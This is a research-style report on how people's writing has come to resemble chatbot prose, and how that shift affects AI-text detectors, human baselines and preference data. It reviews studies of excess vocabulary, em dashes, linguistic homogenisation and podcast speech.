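# When people write like AI: effects on AI-text detectors, human baselines, preference data and alignment targets

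## What it means for people to write like AI, and which measurements rely on human writing

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have a recognisable writing style. They use certain words, punctuation marks and sentence patterns more often than people did before chatbots became common in late 2022. These are called model-typical features. They now appear in a good deal of text published under people's names, and there is some evidence that people have begun to use them in speech too.

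That is a problem for programs that detect AI text, tests that compare models with people, and the training that teaches a chatbot which answers people like. These all depend on a sample of human text, answers or judgments, which this report calls the human reference. If people change how they write, or if models write part of the sample without anyone saying so, the reference changes too.

Take the opening of an invented abstract about sleep:

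> This study delves into the intricate relationship between sleep and memory in older adults. Our findings underscore the importance of a regular bedtime, showcasing recent advancements in the field. Sleep is not merely rest — it is the foundation of learning.

"Delves", "intricate", "underscore", "showcasing" and "advancements" are all on the best-known list of words that ChatGPT overuses. The last sentence has an em dash, and it rejects a claim that nobody made to replace it with a grander one. Barron's found that "it's not X, it's Y" pattern in 208 corporate documents in 2025, according to *Your shareholder letter sounds like ChatGPT wrote it* (Liebergall, 2026).

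The paragraph could have come about in four ways. A model may have written it from the researcher's notes, or the researcher may have drafted it and asked a model to polish the English. Both count as AI-assisted text, whoever is named as the author. The researcher may instead have written every word alone but picked up habits from reading a lot of chatbot prose, which makes it model-influenced writing. Or the researcher may have always written like this.

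Geng and Poibeau (2025) point out in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* that AI text and human text differ in how they were produced, but anyone judging them has only the finished text. Researchers also disagree on what counts as AI text. One definition that Geng and Poibeau quote includes anything a machine "produced, modified, or extended", which would cover a person's draft that AI has polished, while others mention only generation.

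A person's writing may resemble AI because they have always written that way. Boggia (2026), in *Artificial Epanorthosis*, traces the "not X, but Y" figure back to Cicero and counts it in older human prose. It occurs 17.2 times per 10,000 words in a sample of argument from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, against 1.2 times in Wikipedia articles, so a person who writes like Mill will look rather like AI when compared with Wikipedia. The Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters* quotes a journalist who has always used em dashes and now worries each time that readers will suspect AI. People may also be picking up habits from AI, since the same article reports a rise of ChatGPT's favourite words in conversational podcasts, where a model is unlikely to have written the lines.

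### Where model-typical features come from

Developers train a chatbot in several rounds. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text, which produces a base model. Developers then fine-tune it on sample answers (supervised fine-tuning) and train it further on signals of which answers are better. In the classic version of this last step, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people provide the signals by comparing answers. Any of these rounds could in principle lead a model to use words like "delve" unusually often.

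The most careful list of such words is in Juzek and Ward's *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024). They analysed 26.7 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, and found about 7,300 words that had become significantly more frequent between 2020 and 2024. Some, such as "omicron", had an obvious reason to rise. Starting with the steepest rises, they discarded words whose rise science or world events could explain, until they had 50 with no explanation. They then had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write new abstracts from the summaries. The focal words are the 21 of those 50 that ChatGPT also used significantly more than the original authors had.

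The 21 focal words are inflected forms of 14 dictionary words, so "delve", "delves", "delved" and "delving" count as four. "Delves" rose from 0.21 to 14.38 occurrences per million words, "underscores" from 4.50 to 45.19, and "aligns", which had the smallest relative rise, from 1.55 to 5.68. Even after this rise, "delves" appears in only about one abstract in 350. The list also goes out of date as models change. GPT-4o-mini, a later model, used "delves" about an eighth as often as ChatGPT-3.5 did, and "underscores" about seventeen times as often. Almost all of the focal words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT came out, so part of the rise may be ordinary language change.

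Juzek and Ward then tried to find out why ChatGPT overuses the focal words. These words are far rarer in physics and mathematics abstracts, news text and Wikipedia than in ChatGPT's output, which suggests that the training text is not the cause, though OpenAI has not published that text. Samples of different national varieties of English did not support another popular theory, that "delve" is common in the English of the countries where AI companies hire raters, particularly Nigeria. However, the samples are small, at about a million words each.

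To test whether the model's architecture was responsible, they compared two versions of Meta's Llama 2 that share an architecture, one before fine-tuning and RLHF and one after. They measured how predictable human abstracts and ChatGPT's rewrites were to each version, using per-word entropy (lower means more predictable). In the base version, entropy was about the same for the human abstracts and the rewrites (1.616 and 1.633). In the chat version, it was clearly lower for the rewrites (0.886) than for the human abstracts (1.051). The cause is therefore probably something in the later training rather than the architecture, although the comparison cannot separate the effects of fine-tuning from those of RLHF, or the effects of the focal words from those of everything else distinctive in ChatGPT's prose.

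A direct test of RLHF was inconclusive. The researchers recruited 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without focal words, and found no significant preference overall. When "delve" appeared in the first sentence, participants tended to prefer the other abstract, perhaps because they already associated the word with AI.

In a more successful follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 continue the same abstracts from 2020. "Nuanced" was more than eighty times as frequent in the tuned version's text. They used such differences to score texts by how many words they contained that the training had made more common, then chose 30 pairs of abstracts of similar length, each with one high-scoring and one low-scoring abstract. They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, to approximate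 the workforce that rates answers for AI companies. After strict exclusions, 4,039 ratings remained, and 52.4% of them favored the high-scoring abstract.

This is the best experimental evidence that raters like these words, but it is weaker than it looks. The significance test treats every rating as independent, although each participant gave up to twenty. The paper also reports a regression that allows for differences between people and between items, but its small p-value comes from comparing the preference share with zero instead of one half. That regression implies a standard error of about 0.016, which puts the result only about 1.5 standard errors above an even split. Raters also seem to have disliked "nuanced", the word with the largest rise, since they chose the word-heavy version only 46.6% of the time when it contained that word. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word had become notorious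 by then. That is plausible, but if so, present-day raters are poor stand-ins for the people who trained the early chatbots.

Other work links such habits to training on preferences from people or models. In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) studied the Mandarin version of "not X, but Y", which five commercial models use 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely as a human reference. In the public preference collections behind two open models, Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, the preferred answers contained the construction more often than the rejected ones, by a relative 14.7% and 26.5%. Language models judged those answers, so the figures are not direct evidence of what human raters prefer. In open models that publish their intermediate versions, the construction became more frequent after supervised fine-tuning and, in the two cases where the researchers could check, again after preference training.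 But ten of the twelve open versions stayed well below the human rate, so these results don't explain why the commercial models are so far above it. Peng and colleagues note that their work is observational.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives the clearest case of a training signal causing a verbal tic, drawing on the company's own records. "Goblin" became 175% more frequent in ChatGPT after the launch of GPT-5.1. Staff traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, this reward gave higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" than to answers to the same problem without them. The tic then appeared outside that personality, and a search of the examples used to fine-tune a later model found many more instances of "goblin". The case shows that a reward can introduce a word and that later training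 can spread it. But OpenAI designed this reward for a particular style, so the case does not establish whether ordinary raters caused models to overuse "delve".

Some evidence also points to training before the preference stage. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 models for one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a tree" (95% of answers were "oak"). In open models, supervised fine-tuning was the largest single step toward these shared answers, and later stages changed little. However, one-word answers are quite different from prose style, and Parikh cites other work that attributes the effect to preference training. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, investigated why models' stories so often feature a lighthouse keeper called Elias. In one open model, only about 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in its later training contained any of the telltale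 words, so a pattern need not be common in the data to dominate the output.

Em dashes may have a different origin. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) treats them as a leftover from training on text with markdown, a simple code for headings and lists, while 99% Invisible's *The Em Dash* quotes the view that models picked them up from classic literature. Training after the base model seems to produce much of the overuse. Human preferences probably contribute, but apparently nobody has measured how much.

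### Three uses of a human reference

A detector is a program that scores how likely a text is to have come from a model. It labels a text as AI if the score is above a chosen threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts that get the AI label, and recall is the share of AI-written texts that get it. Lowering the threshold raises both. Accuracy alone doesn't show which kind of error a detector makes. As Geng and Poibeau observe, 85% accuracy means 15% errors, which may be false accusations, missed AI text or a mixture. Estimating the false-positive rate requires texts known to be written by people.

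A human baseline is the measured performance or behaviour of people on a task that researchers also give to a model. Parikh's census compares models' answers with records of what people say when asked to name members of a category. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of 20 categories. Without this baseline, researchers could not tell whether the models' 95% agreement on "oak" was higher than people's.

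Preference data are records of which of two or more answers a person judged better. Developers seldom use them raw. They train a reward model, a second program that gives any answer a numerical score, so that its scores reproduce the recorded choices. In the usual formula, which Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, set out, the probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 depends only on the difference between their scores:

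P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂))

Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 0.4 gives about 60%. The developer then adjusts the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty of strength β for straying far from its earlier behaviour. Ideally, this multiplies the odds of giving answer 1 rather than answer 2 by e^((s₁ − s₂)/β). Juzek and Ward's 52.4% corresponds to a score difference of just under 0.1. With β at 0.1, that difference multiplies the odds of giving the word-heavy answer rather than the other by about 2.6.

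Reward models can also amplify the preferences in their training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined a sample of this data. When only one of two answers had a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one had jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. The researchers then built pairs of answers that differed mainly in one such feature. Across five features, a feature's presence had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. A chatbot trained with such a reward model can therefore use more jargon than its raters would have wanted.

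### What happens when the reference changes

All three uses depend on the assumptions that the human reference is independent of the model and that it stays the same over time. A small invented example shows why these assumptions matter.

Suppose that in 2021 a research group asks 100 people to summarise a news article, and 10 of the summaries contain at least one feature from a fixed list. A chatbot does the same task 100 times, and 60 of its summaries contain at least one. A crude detector that flags any summary with a listed feature therefore has a false-positive rate of 10% and a recall of 60%. The human baseline is 50 percentage points below the chatbot's rate. The group also shows 100 raters two summaries that are identical except that one contains a listed feature. Half the raters prefer each version, and a reward model gives both the same score.

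In 2026 the group repeats everything with new people and the same chatbot. This time 30 of the 100 human summaries contain a listed feature, and 60 of the 100 raters choose the version that has it. The detector now seems to have a false-positive rate of 30%. The gap between people and chatbot has shrunk to 30 points, and the reward model scores the version with the feature 0.4 higher.

One possibility is that 40 of the 100 participants had the chatbot write their summary without saying so. At the old rates, 24 of those 40 texts would contain a listed feature, as would 6 of the 60 that people wrote themselves. The detector would appear to make 30 errors, but it would be right about 24 of those texts. Its false-positive rate on text people actually wrote would still be 10%, and the gap between the rates for chatbot and human text would still be 50 points. Similarly, 40 of the 100 raters may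 have pasted the pair into a chatbot that picks the version with the feature three times in four, while the other 60 split evenly. That version would then get 60 votes, and the reward model would learn the chatbot's choices as if they were human preferences.

The other possibility is that everyone did their own work and people have changed. Then the false-positive rate really is 30%, and a university that relies on the 2021 figure will accuse three times as many innocent students as it expects. The 30-point gap is also real, but a paper claiming that the chatbot had become more human-like would be wrong, because the people changed and the chatbot didn't. The raters also do like the feature, possibly because earlier chatbots accustomed them to it.

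Undisclosed AI use breaks the assumption of independence because it contaminates the sample, even though the people themselves write as they did before. Editing with AI also breaks it, to a degree that depends on how much the model rewrote. Absorption breaks the assumption of stability because the way people write has changed, even though the sample accurately records what they wrote. It also compromises independence in a looser sense, because the model caused the change. A person who always wrote this way breaks neither assumption, but a reference sample with too few such people will understate the false-positive rate. Stability can also fail without AI, as the early rise of the focal words suggests. The general term for such change, whatever its cause, is human drift.

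The group would need to know whether it was facing contamination or absorption. It could repair a contaminated sample by finding and removing the 40 summaries, or by watching people write next time. With absorption, there are no particular writers to exclude, so the group has to decide whether its question was about how people wrote in 2021 or how they write now.

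## Measuring the change in published writing

Researchers usually measure how far published writing has moved towards the style of chatbots by comparing it with a projection from earlier trends. They choose features to count and a baseline period before chatbots became common, project how often each feature would have appeared if the trends from that period had continued, and compare the projection with what people published. Epidemiologists estimate a pandemic's death toll in much the same way, by comparing actual deaths with the number expected without the pandemic.

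Dashes show how the choice of feature can distort a measurement of change. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) covers 44 years of papers from CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. The em dash is absent from the files for 1982 to 1990, 1996, 1998 and 2000 because of how computers encoded the character, not how people wrote. Counting em dashes, en dashes, double hyphens and spaced hyphens together removes the problem. Dash use then looks very stable for most of the period, and the recent rise can't be an encoding artefact. Hyphens inside words also rose by 53% between 2020 and 2026, but this probably reflects what the papers are about, since it fits the spread of compounds such as "human-AI" and "LLM-based".

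### Excess vocabulary in biomedical papers

The best-known version of the procedure comes from Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, who applied it to 15.1 million PubMed abstracts from 2010 to 2024. For each word and year they calculated the share of abstracts that contain the word at least once. They then projected a share for 2024 from the two years before ChatGPT could have had much effect:

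expected share in 2024 = share in 2022 + 2 × (share in 2022 − share in 2021)

For a word that was becoming rarer, the expected share is its 2022 share, which makes the estimate of any excess cautious. Suppose a word appears in 10% of abstracts in 2021 and 11% in 2022. At that rate of increase, its expected share for 2024 is 13%. If it appears in 18% of abstracts that year, the gap is 5 percentage points, and the ratio is about 1.4, meaning the word is about 1.4 times as common as expected.

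The two measures highlight different words. "Delves" was 28 times as common as expected in 2024, but it is so rare that its gap was small. "Potential" had a modest ratio but a gap of 5.2 points. If language models are responsible for that gap, at least 5.2% of abstracts were written or edited with one. The true share would be higher, because a model can edit an abstract without adding "potential".

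Word use changes for many reasons, so Kobak and colleagues repeated the calculation for earlier years. Some words had high ratios then too, such as "Zika", which reached 40 in 2017, but no word had a gap above one point between 2013 and 2019. The pandemic then produced 190 excess words in 2021, almost all about the disease and its treatment. In 2024 there were 454 excess words, and 379 were style words, mostly verbs and adjectives that would fit a paper on any subject. The researchers classified words as content or style without knowing which year each came from. The contrast between 2021 and 2024 is the strongest reason to think that something other than a new research topic changed the abstracts.

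To get a better lower bound, they counted abstracts that contained at least one word from a set. A set of 291 rarer style words gave a gap of 13.6 points, and a separate set of ten common ones, including "across", "crucial" and "insights", gave 13.4. The average, 13.5%, is their lower bound on the share of 2024 abstracts that a model helped to write. However, they chose both sets to make the gap large, from words already known to have risen. With over a million abstracts a year, chance can't have contributed much to the gap, but the sets could include a style word that was becoming fashionable for unrelated reasons.

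Two of the paper's four authors, working with a new colleague, have since argued that this figure was far too low. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, used 1.19 million full papers from 2017 to 2025 and a five-year trend in place of the two-year one. Their example is "these". In December 2025 it appeared in 50% of abstracts, against an expected 33%, so the gap is 17 points. However, about a third of the abstracts that models edited would have contained "these" anyway, and the gap leaves those out. If β is the share of AI-assisted abstracts, then:

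observed share = (1 − β) × share in human text + β × share in AI-assisted text

Rearranging gives:

β = (observed − human) / (AI-assisted − human)

We don't know what share of AI-assisted abstracts contain "these", but it can't be more than 100%. Setting that share to 1 gives β ≥ (0.50 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 25%. Nearly every AI-assisted text should contain at least one word from a large enough set, so using such a set should bring the lower bound close to the true value of β.

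This method estimates that 31% of abstracts were AI-assisted in 2024, more than double the earlier bound, and 68% in December 2025. The December estimate for full papers is 89%, but a paper counts even if only one section was edited with AI, so models may have written less than 89% of the text. For random 255-word passages, the estimate was 68% in discussion sections and 32% in methods sections.

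Holzwarth and colleagues tested the method on simulated documents and recovered the true share to within two percentage points every time. But they gave the simulation the correct human word frequencies, so the test confirmed the algebra but didn't test the projection of those frequencies, which is the part most likely to fail. They acknowledge that a straight-line projection from 2018–2022 becomes less reliable each year.

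### News in 34 languages

Researchers can also choose features from a model's output without looking at whether people have started using them. Juzek (2026) did this in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, using sentences from online news. For each language, he took up to 100,000 sentences from 2020 and 2021, cut them in half, had GPT-4.1-mini complete them, and compared the first twelve words of each completion with the first twelve of the real ending. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's completions and 16 of the human endings. Verbs with that meaning were among the model's 200 most overused content words in 24 of the 34 languages.

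Juzek then measured how often the 20 content words that the model overused most in each language appeared in actual news. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, these words became 15.1% more frequent on average, while comparison words, which the model and people used equally often, became 4.5% less frequent. In ten languages with data back to 2012, the frequency of a selection of the overused words changed little until 2022 and then rose considerably.

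The change varied widely between languages. Use of the words rose by 88.9% in Romanian, 70.8% in German and 25.5% in English, but fell in eight languages, including Persian (by 33.2%), Japanese and Korean. The average rise drops to 9.9% with the top 50 words instead of the top 20. All 34 changes are statistically significant, though with billions of words almost any change would be. A more serious problem is that the mix of news sites varies from year to year, and the data don't record which site a sentence came from. The comparison words help with this, but a shift from, say, short agency reports to longer features could affect "emphasize" more than it affects them.

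Even so, this is good evidence that the change extends beyond scientific English. The change is smaller in journalism, perhaps because journalists tend to be highly proficient in the language they publish in and are less likely to need a model to fix their prose.

### The web as a whole

A word list can show that a collection has changed, but it is little help in judging a single page. To assess individual pages, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center used a detector in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* They sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots of the web between January 2021 and July 2026, all from the public archive Common Crawl, for a total of 490,000 pages. They ran every page through Open Pangram, which gives a score from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI), and counted a page as showing signs of AI if it scored at least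 0.2.

In July 2026, 10% of pages did. Many of the others date from before ChatGPT, so the share among new pages is more informative. Among pages with a publication date after 30 November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, it was 35%. This figure is less certain because only 10% to 15% of pages have a publication date in their code, according to Pew Research Center's description of its methods. The 35% therefore comes from at most 1,500 pages, probably from sites that are unlike the rest of the web. Dolezal and colleagues, who used the Internet Archive and a different method, also found 35% for newly published websites.

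The detector also flagged roughly 1% of pages from 2021 and 2022. Pew attributes this mostly to false positives, since Pangram's commercial model flagged very few of the same pages. The two models agreed on 96% of the 62,370 pages that went through both, but much of that agreement would be expected by chance because both label most pages human. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement. In early 2026 the detector flagged 9.4% of .com pages, but 4.6% of .org pages and only about 1% of .edu and .gov pages.

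Bestvater and colleagues also counted particular features, with these results per 10,000 words:

| Feature | Early 2023 | Early 2024 | Early 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Em dashes | 5.8 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 11.2 |
| AI vocabulary | 11.9 | 25.7 | 24.8 | 26.0 |
| "It's not just X, it's Y" | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 2.4 |

The vocabulary list has 27 entries, from "tapestry" and "delve" to ordinary words such as "key" and "significant". The frequency of these words doubled within a year and then levelled off, whereas the frequency of em dashes changed little until 2025 and then nearly doubled. Differences in how models write would explain this pattern better than a single cause, such as a steady increase in AI-assisted pages, which should have made the features rise more or less together.

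These counts also lack a baseline from before chatbots, because they cover only pages published after ChatGPT's release. The early 2023 column comes from dated pages published in the first few months after the release. These must have been few, and some may already have been AI-assisted. "Doubled since 2023" is therefore a weaker claim than the comparisons with 2022 in the biomedical work.

### Less variety between writers

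If many people pass their drafts through the same few models, their writing should become more alike, even in texts without the well-known AI words. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026), Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues looked for this effect in more than 880,000 texts. For the historical part, they used 318,490 Reddit stories, 379,583 local news articles from Patch and 80,238 computer science preprints from arXiv. They scored each text for the complexity of its writing and measured how much the scores varied within each month.

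After ChatGPT's launch, this variation declined in all three collections. An immediate drop at launch is statistically significant only for Patch. For arXiv the immediate change is close to zero, and for Reddit the estimate is an increase. The paper's discussion and the press summary, Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026), nevertheless describe an immediate shock at launch. Variation among the arXiv papers was already shrinking before 2022, although the decline became steeper afterwards.

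To link the decline to AI, Sourati and colleagues tested whether the monthly share of AI text helped predict later changes in variation. It did for arXiv, with a lag of up to five months, and for Reddit, with a lag of up to twenty, but not for Patch, the only source with a sudden drop. That drop came at launch, before many local reporters could have adopted the tool, so it might just as well have come from a change at Patch itself.

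Sourati and colleagues measured AI use with a detector called Binoculars, which may miss text that AI has only polished. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) found no change in the average Binoculars score of real arXiv abstracts from 2018 to 2025, and having GPT-4o-mini revise the abstracts barely changed their scores. Sourati and colleagues say that the detector responds mainly to largely AI-written text. If it misses most polishing, the predictive link for arXiv depends on a small and perhaps unusual group of papers.

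Their experiments are more convincing. They took 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 arXiv texts from before ChatGPT and had three models rewrite them with neutral instructions, such as to rephrase the text or fix its grammar. The meaning hardly changed, but the variation in complexity fell in most combinations of model, instruction and source, by 21% to 50% where the drop was significant. Among the exceptions, the variation rose when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the arXiv texts, though not significantly.

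Rewriting also removed clues to who the writer was. The researchers collected essays, social media posts, political speeches and other texts by people whose traits they knew, and trained programs on the original versions to guess those traits. On the rewritten versions, the programs' F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, fell by between 0.05 and 0.09 depending on the trait. The score for age fell most, from 0.35 to 0.26, close to the 0.24 expected from random guessing. For the other traits, the programs still did clearly better than chance. Their errors on rewritten texts leaned toward guessing that the writer was older, male or a Democrat.

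Some familiar links between words and personality also disappeared. Using long words correlated with openness to experience in the original texts but not in the rewritten ones, presumably because the models added long words to everyone's writing. Swearing was still informative about personality. Part of the drop in accuracy may have occurred because the programs were trained only on unedited text. A program trained on rewritten text might recover some of that accuracy.

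### Words that writers learn to avoid

All of these measurements assume that a feature continues to indicate AI use, but writers also read about these signs and may change their writing. Geng and Trotta tracked words in the abstracts of 1.29 million arXiv papers submitted between 2018 and 2024. In March and April 2024, two widely read studies by Liang and colleagues named "intricate", "pivotal", "realm", "showcasing" and several other words as typical of ChatGPT. The frequency of these words, and of "delve", began to fall in April. "Significant" and "additionally" kept becoming more common; ChatGPT also favours them, but they attract less suspicion. "Is" and "are", which ChatGPT tends to avoid, kept becoming less common.

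The decline may have happened because authors began deleting the notorious words or because the models changed. A study by Leiter and colleagues attributed it to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Geng and Trotta reply that the decline began too early for that, and they seem to be right about the first month or so. But newer models probably contributed later, since GPT-4o-mini used "delves" much less often in Juzek and Ward's comparison. Authors can also tell a model which words to avoid. When Geng and Trotta told GPT-4o-mini not to use four of the words, it used them less but didn't stop entirely.

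Words go in and out of fashion in academic prose anyway, so a few hand-picked examples can't show that something new is happening. Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg (2026), in *LLM Detection as an Intervention*, therefore looked beyond the well-known word lists and compared the period since ChatGPT with earlier periods in the past decade. They found that it has become more common for words in arXiv abstracts to rise and then fall in frequency.

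The paper also gives a mathematical model of how the markers could fall without a fall in AI use. In the model, writers decide how much of a task to give to an AI and how much to edit the result, and they are penalised if the text looks like AI to a detector. A writer who faces no penalty may limit AI use because the AI's mannerisms make the text worse. The penalty gives the writer a reason to remove the mannerisms, and once they are gone, the AI's other strengths make it worth using more. Some writers in the model therefore use AI more because of the detector. These writers are idealised, and the paper doesn't measure whether real ones behave this way.

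The evidence that people avoid em dashes is so far mostly personal. In Dead Language Society's *Leave the em-dash alone*, the writer describes replacing them with semicolons, colons or full stops in case readers suspect AI, and cites a participant in an 18-month study of professional writers who deliberately chose a less elegant sentence for the same reason. Yet em dash use is still rising overall. Brewster (2026) counted em dashes in 1,276 essays from 143 Substack newsletters and found a 5.7-fold rise since before ChatGPT, to nearly five per 1,000 words in early 2026. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) reports increased use in US congressional press releases between 2021 and 2025, and *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) reports increased use in medical preprints. If many people are giving up em dashes, AI-assisted text is adding more than they remove. That may not last, because OpenAI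 announced in November 2025 that it had tuned GPT-5.1 to leave them out when users ask.

A list of marker words therefore goes out of date as models stop producing the words and writers start removing them. Pew's figures may already show this. Between early 2024 and early 2026, the AI vocabulary stayed at about 25 uses per 10,000 words, while the share of .com pages that the detector flagged rose from 3.8% to 9.4%. (The two series cover different sets of pages, so the comparison is only suggestive.) Researchers who keep an old list will underestimate AI use, but updating it every year makes the years hard to compare. Geng and Trotta recommend tracking very common words, including those that models avoid, because people rarely think to edit words like "is". However, ordinary changes in style and subject also affect how often these words appear.

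Longer lists of style words go out of date more slowly. Almost all of the 379 style words from the biomedical study were still more common in 2025 than in 2022, regardless of how the use of "delve" had changed.

### Why the totals don't show who chose the words

The formula for β has three unknowns: the share of texts that are AI-assisted, the frequency of a word in those texts, and its current frequency in text that people write alone. Published text shows only how often the word appears overall. Holzwarth and colleagues deal with this by assuming that people would have kept using words as they did before 2023.

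Other assumptions fit the data equally well. "These" appeared in 50% of abstracts in December 2025. If people still use it in 33% of the abstracts they write alone, models helped with at least a quarter of all abstracts. If models helped with only 15% and put "these" in 80% of them, people must now use it in about 45% of the abstracts they write alone. With no AI assistance, that figure would have to be 50%. If people now avoid a word, its frequency in their own writing is lower than the projection, and the method will underestimate AI use. Kobak and colleagues say their approach can't distinguish direct use of a model from borrowed words, though they expect borrowing to be much smaller and slower.

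How much this matters depends on the size of the gap between the observed and expected shares, and some of the published gaps are very small. Holzwarth and colleagues compared countries by the share of full papers that contained at least one word from a list. In 2025 that share was 95% for the UK, and they estimated AI use there at 28%. For the formula to give 28%, the expected share must have been about 93%. The estimate therefore depends on a difference of two percentage points, which British researchers could have produced by picking up a few words from what they read. For China, the observed share was 97% and the estimate was 82%, which implies an expected share of about 83%. Borrowing would have to be very widespread to account for a gap of 14 points in three years.

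The other measurements also cannot separate text written by a model from text written by people who have picked up its style. A detector scores only the finished text, so a person who has absorbed enough model-typical phrasing could write a page that crosses Pew's threshold. The variation between Reddit stories would shrink whether people ran them through a chatbot or had all been reading the same chatbot's prose. Juzek describes his findings as correlational, and suggests that repeated exposure may make words that models use unusually often feel more natural to writers.

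There are some hints that direct AI use accounts for most of the change, at least in science. In *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025), Kousha and Thelwall found that the marker words increasingly appear in the same papers. In 2024, 59% of the full papers that contained "delve" also contained "underscore". A model that edits a whole paper would produce such clusters, whereas people who pick up the words one at a time would tend to use fewer of them together. However, someone who reads a lot of chatbot output might pick up several at once.

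Holzwarth and colleagues also cite some outside support from a survey by the publisher Wiley, in which over 70% of respondents in mid-2025 said they used language models for writing assistance. This matches their estimates only roughly, because the survey counts people who ever use a model, while the word counts concern papers. The survey figure could also be too low, since some researchers may not admit to using AI. There is no comparable figure for borrowing in published writing, so researchers have looked for it in speech.

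## Testing whether people pick up AI wording themselves

When people talk without a script, they choose most of their words as they go, so if they begin to say "delve" more often, the word has probably become part of how they speak. Recordings don't show where the speakers got the word. An experiment can, because researchers randomly assign the words each participant encounters, but experiments tend to be short and artificial.

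Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) used both methods in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*. The July 2026 version of their paper covers more podcasts than earlier versions and adds the experiment, so older press reports give different figures. Yakura told Scientific American that he started the project after noticing that he was using "delve" more.

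### Podcasts before and after ChatGPT

The researchers first needed a list of ChatGPT's favourite words that didn't depend on which words had become popular since its release. They had three GPT models polish, improve or clarify about 18,000 scientific abstracts, and gave each word a score:

GPT score = ln(odds that an edited abstract contains the word) − ln(odds that an original contains it)

If a word appears in 1% of the originals and 10% of the edited versions, its odds rise elevenfold, from 1:99 to 1:9, and its score is about 2.4. "Delve" scored above 4, so editing raised its odds more than 50-fold.

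They then collected 1.4 million English-language podcast episodes from 2017 to April 2026 and discarded those without a real exchange between at least two speakers. Conversations can be scripted too, so three people rated 399 episodes for spontaneity by listening for hesitations, repetitions and slips. The researchers trained an audio classifier on these ratings, and it was about 90% accurate on episodes not used in training. After this filtering, 824,634 episodes (737,083 hours) remained. They transcribed everything with the same program, because YouTube's transcripts show a sudden rise in "um" from May 2020 that probably reflects a change of software. They also had a language model check what ambiguous words meant, so that mentions of Taylor Swift didn't count as uses of "swift".

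To estimate how common each word would have become without ChatGPT, they built a synthetic control. The method is best known from a study of California's tobacco laws, which compared the state with a weighted mixture of other states. Here the mixture consists of other words, called donors. Its weights can't be negative, they add up to one, and the researchers choose them so that the mixture follows the target word as closely as possible before the release. An invented example with two donors, giving the share of episodes that contain each word, shows how this works:

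| | 2021 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target word | 2.0% | 2.4% | 3.9% |
| Donor A | 1.0% | 1.6% | 1.8% |
| Donor B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 3.4% |
| Half A, half B | 2.0% | 2.4% | 2.6% |

An equal mixture of the donors matches the target word exactly in 2021 and 2022. In 2024 the mixture reaches 2.6%, so the target word is 50% more common than expected. Extending the word's own trend in a straight line, as the studies of biomedical abstracts did, would have given an expected share of 3.2% and an excess of only 22%. The donors show that growth in words with a similar history slowed after 2022, which a straight line misses. The actual study matched six years of monthly data and used logarithms of the shares.

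The donor words must not have been affected by ChatGPT, so the researchers used only words that it neither favours nor avoids when editing. They also excluded the 20 words closest in meaning to the target, since "explore", for example, might be used less if people switched to "delve". From the rest they took the 100 words whose past use was most similar to the target's. The resulting mixture for "delve" consists mainly of "arc" (24%), "dose" (20%), "convey" (16%), "trauma" (12%) and "Mars" (11%).

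These words can also become more or less common for unrelated reasons. "Dose" may well have become less common after 2022 as people stopped talking about vaccines, which would lower the projection for "delve" and make its rise look bigger. If its use had halved, the projection would be about 13% too low. But the result for "delve" doesn't seem to depend on this particular mixture. The researchers repeated the analysis with only ten donors, with different weights and without the restrictions on donor words, and "delve" still stood out, though the statistical evidence was weaker in some versions.

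They used a placebo test to judge how unusual the result was. They treated each of the 100 donor words in turn as if ChatGPT favoured it, built a synthetic control for it, and compared the size of the errors before and after ChatGPT's release. If many of these words had departed from their controls as much as "delve" did, the method would be finding effects where there were none. No donor word did, so "delve" ranked first of 101 words. This gives a p-value of 1/101, or about 0.01, the lowest possible with 100 placebos.

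In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was 44% more common than expected between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). The estimates for education and business were a little over 30%, but less certain. In a sample drawn without regard to topic, the rise was 9%, which could easily be due to chance, and in sports podcasts "delve" was 7% less common than expected. So the evidence for this word comes mainly from people who talk about science and technology for an audience.

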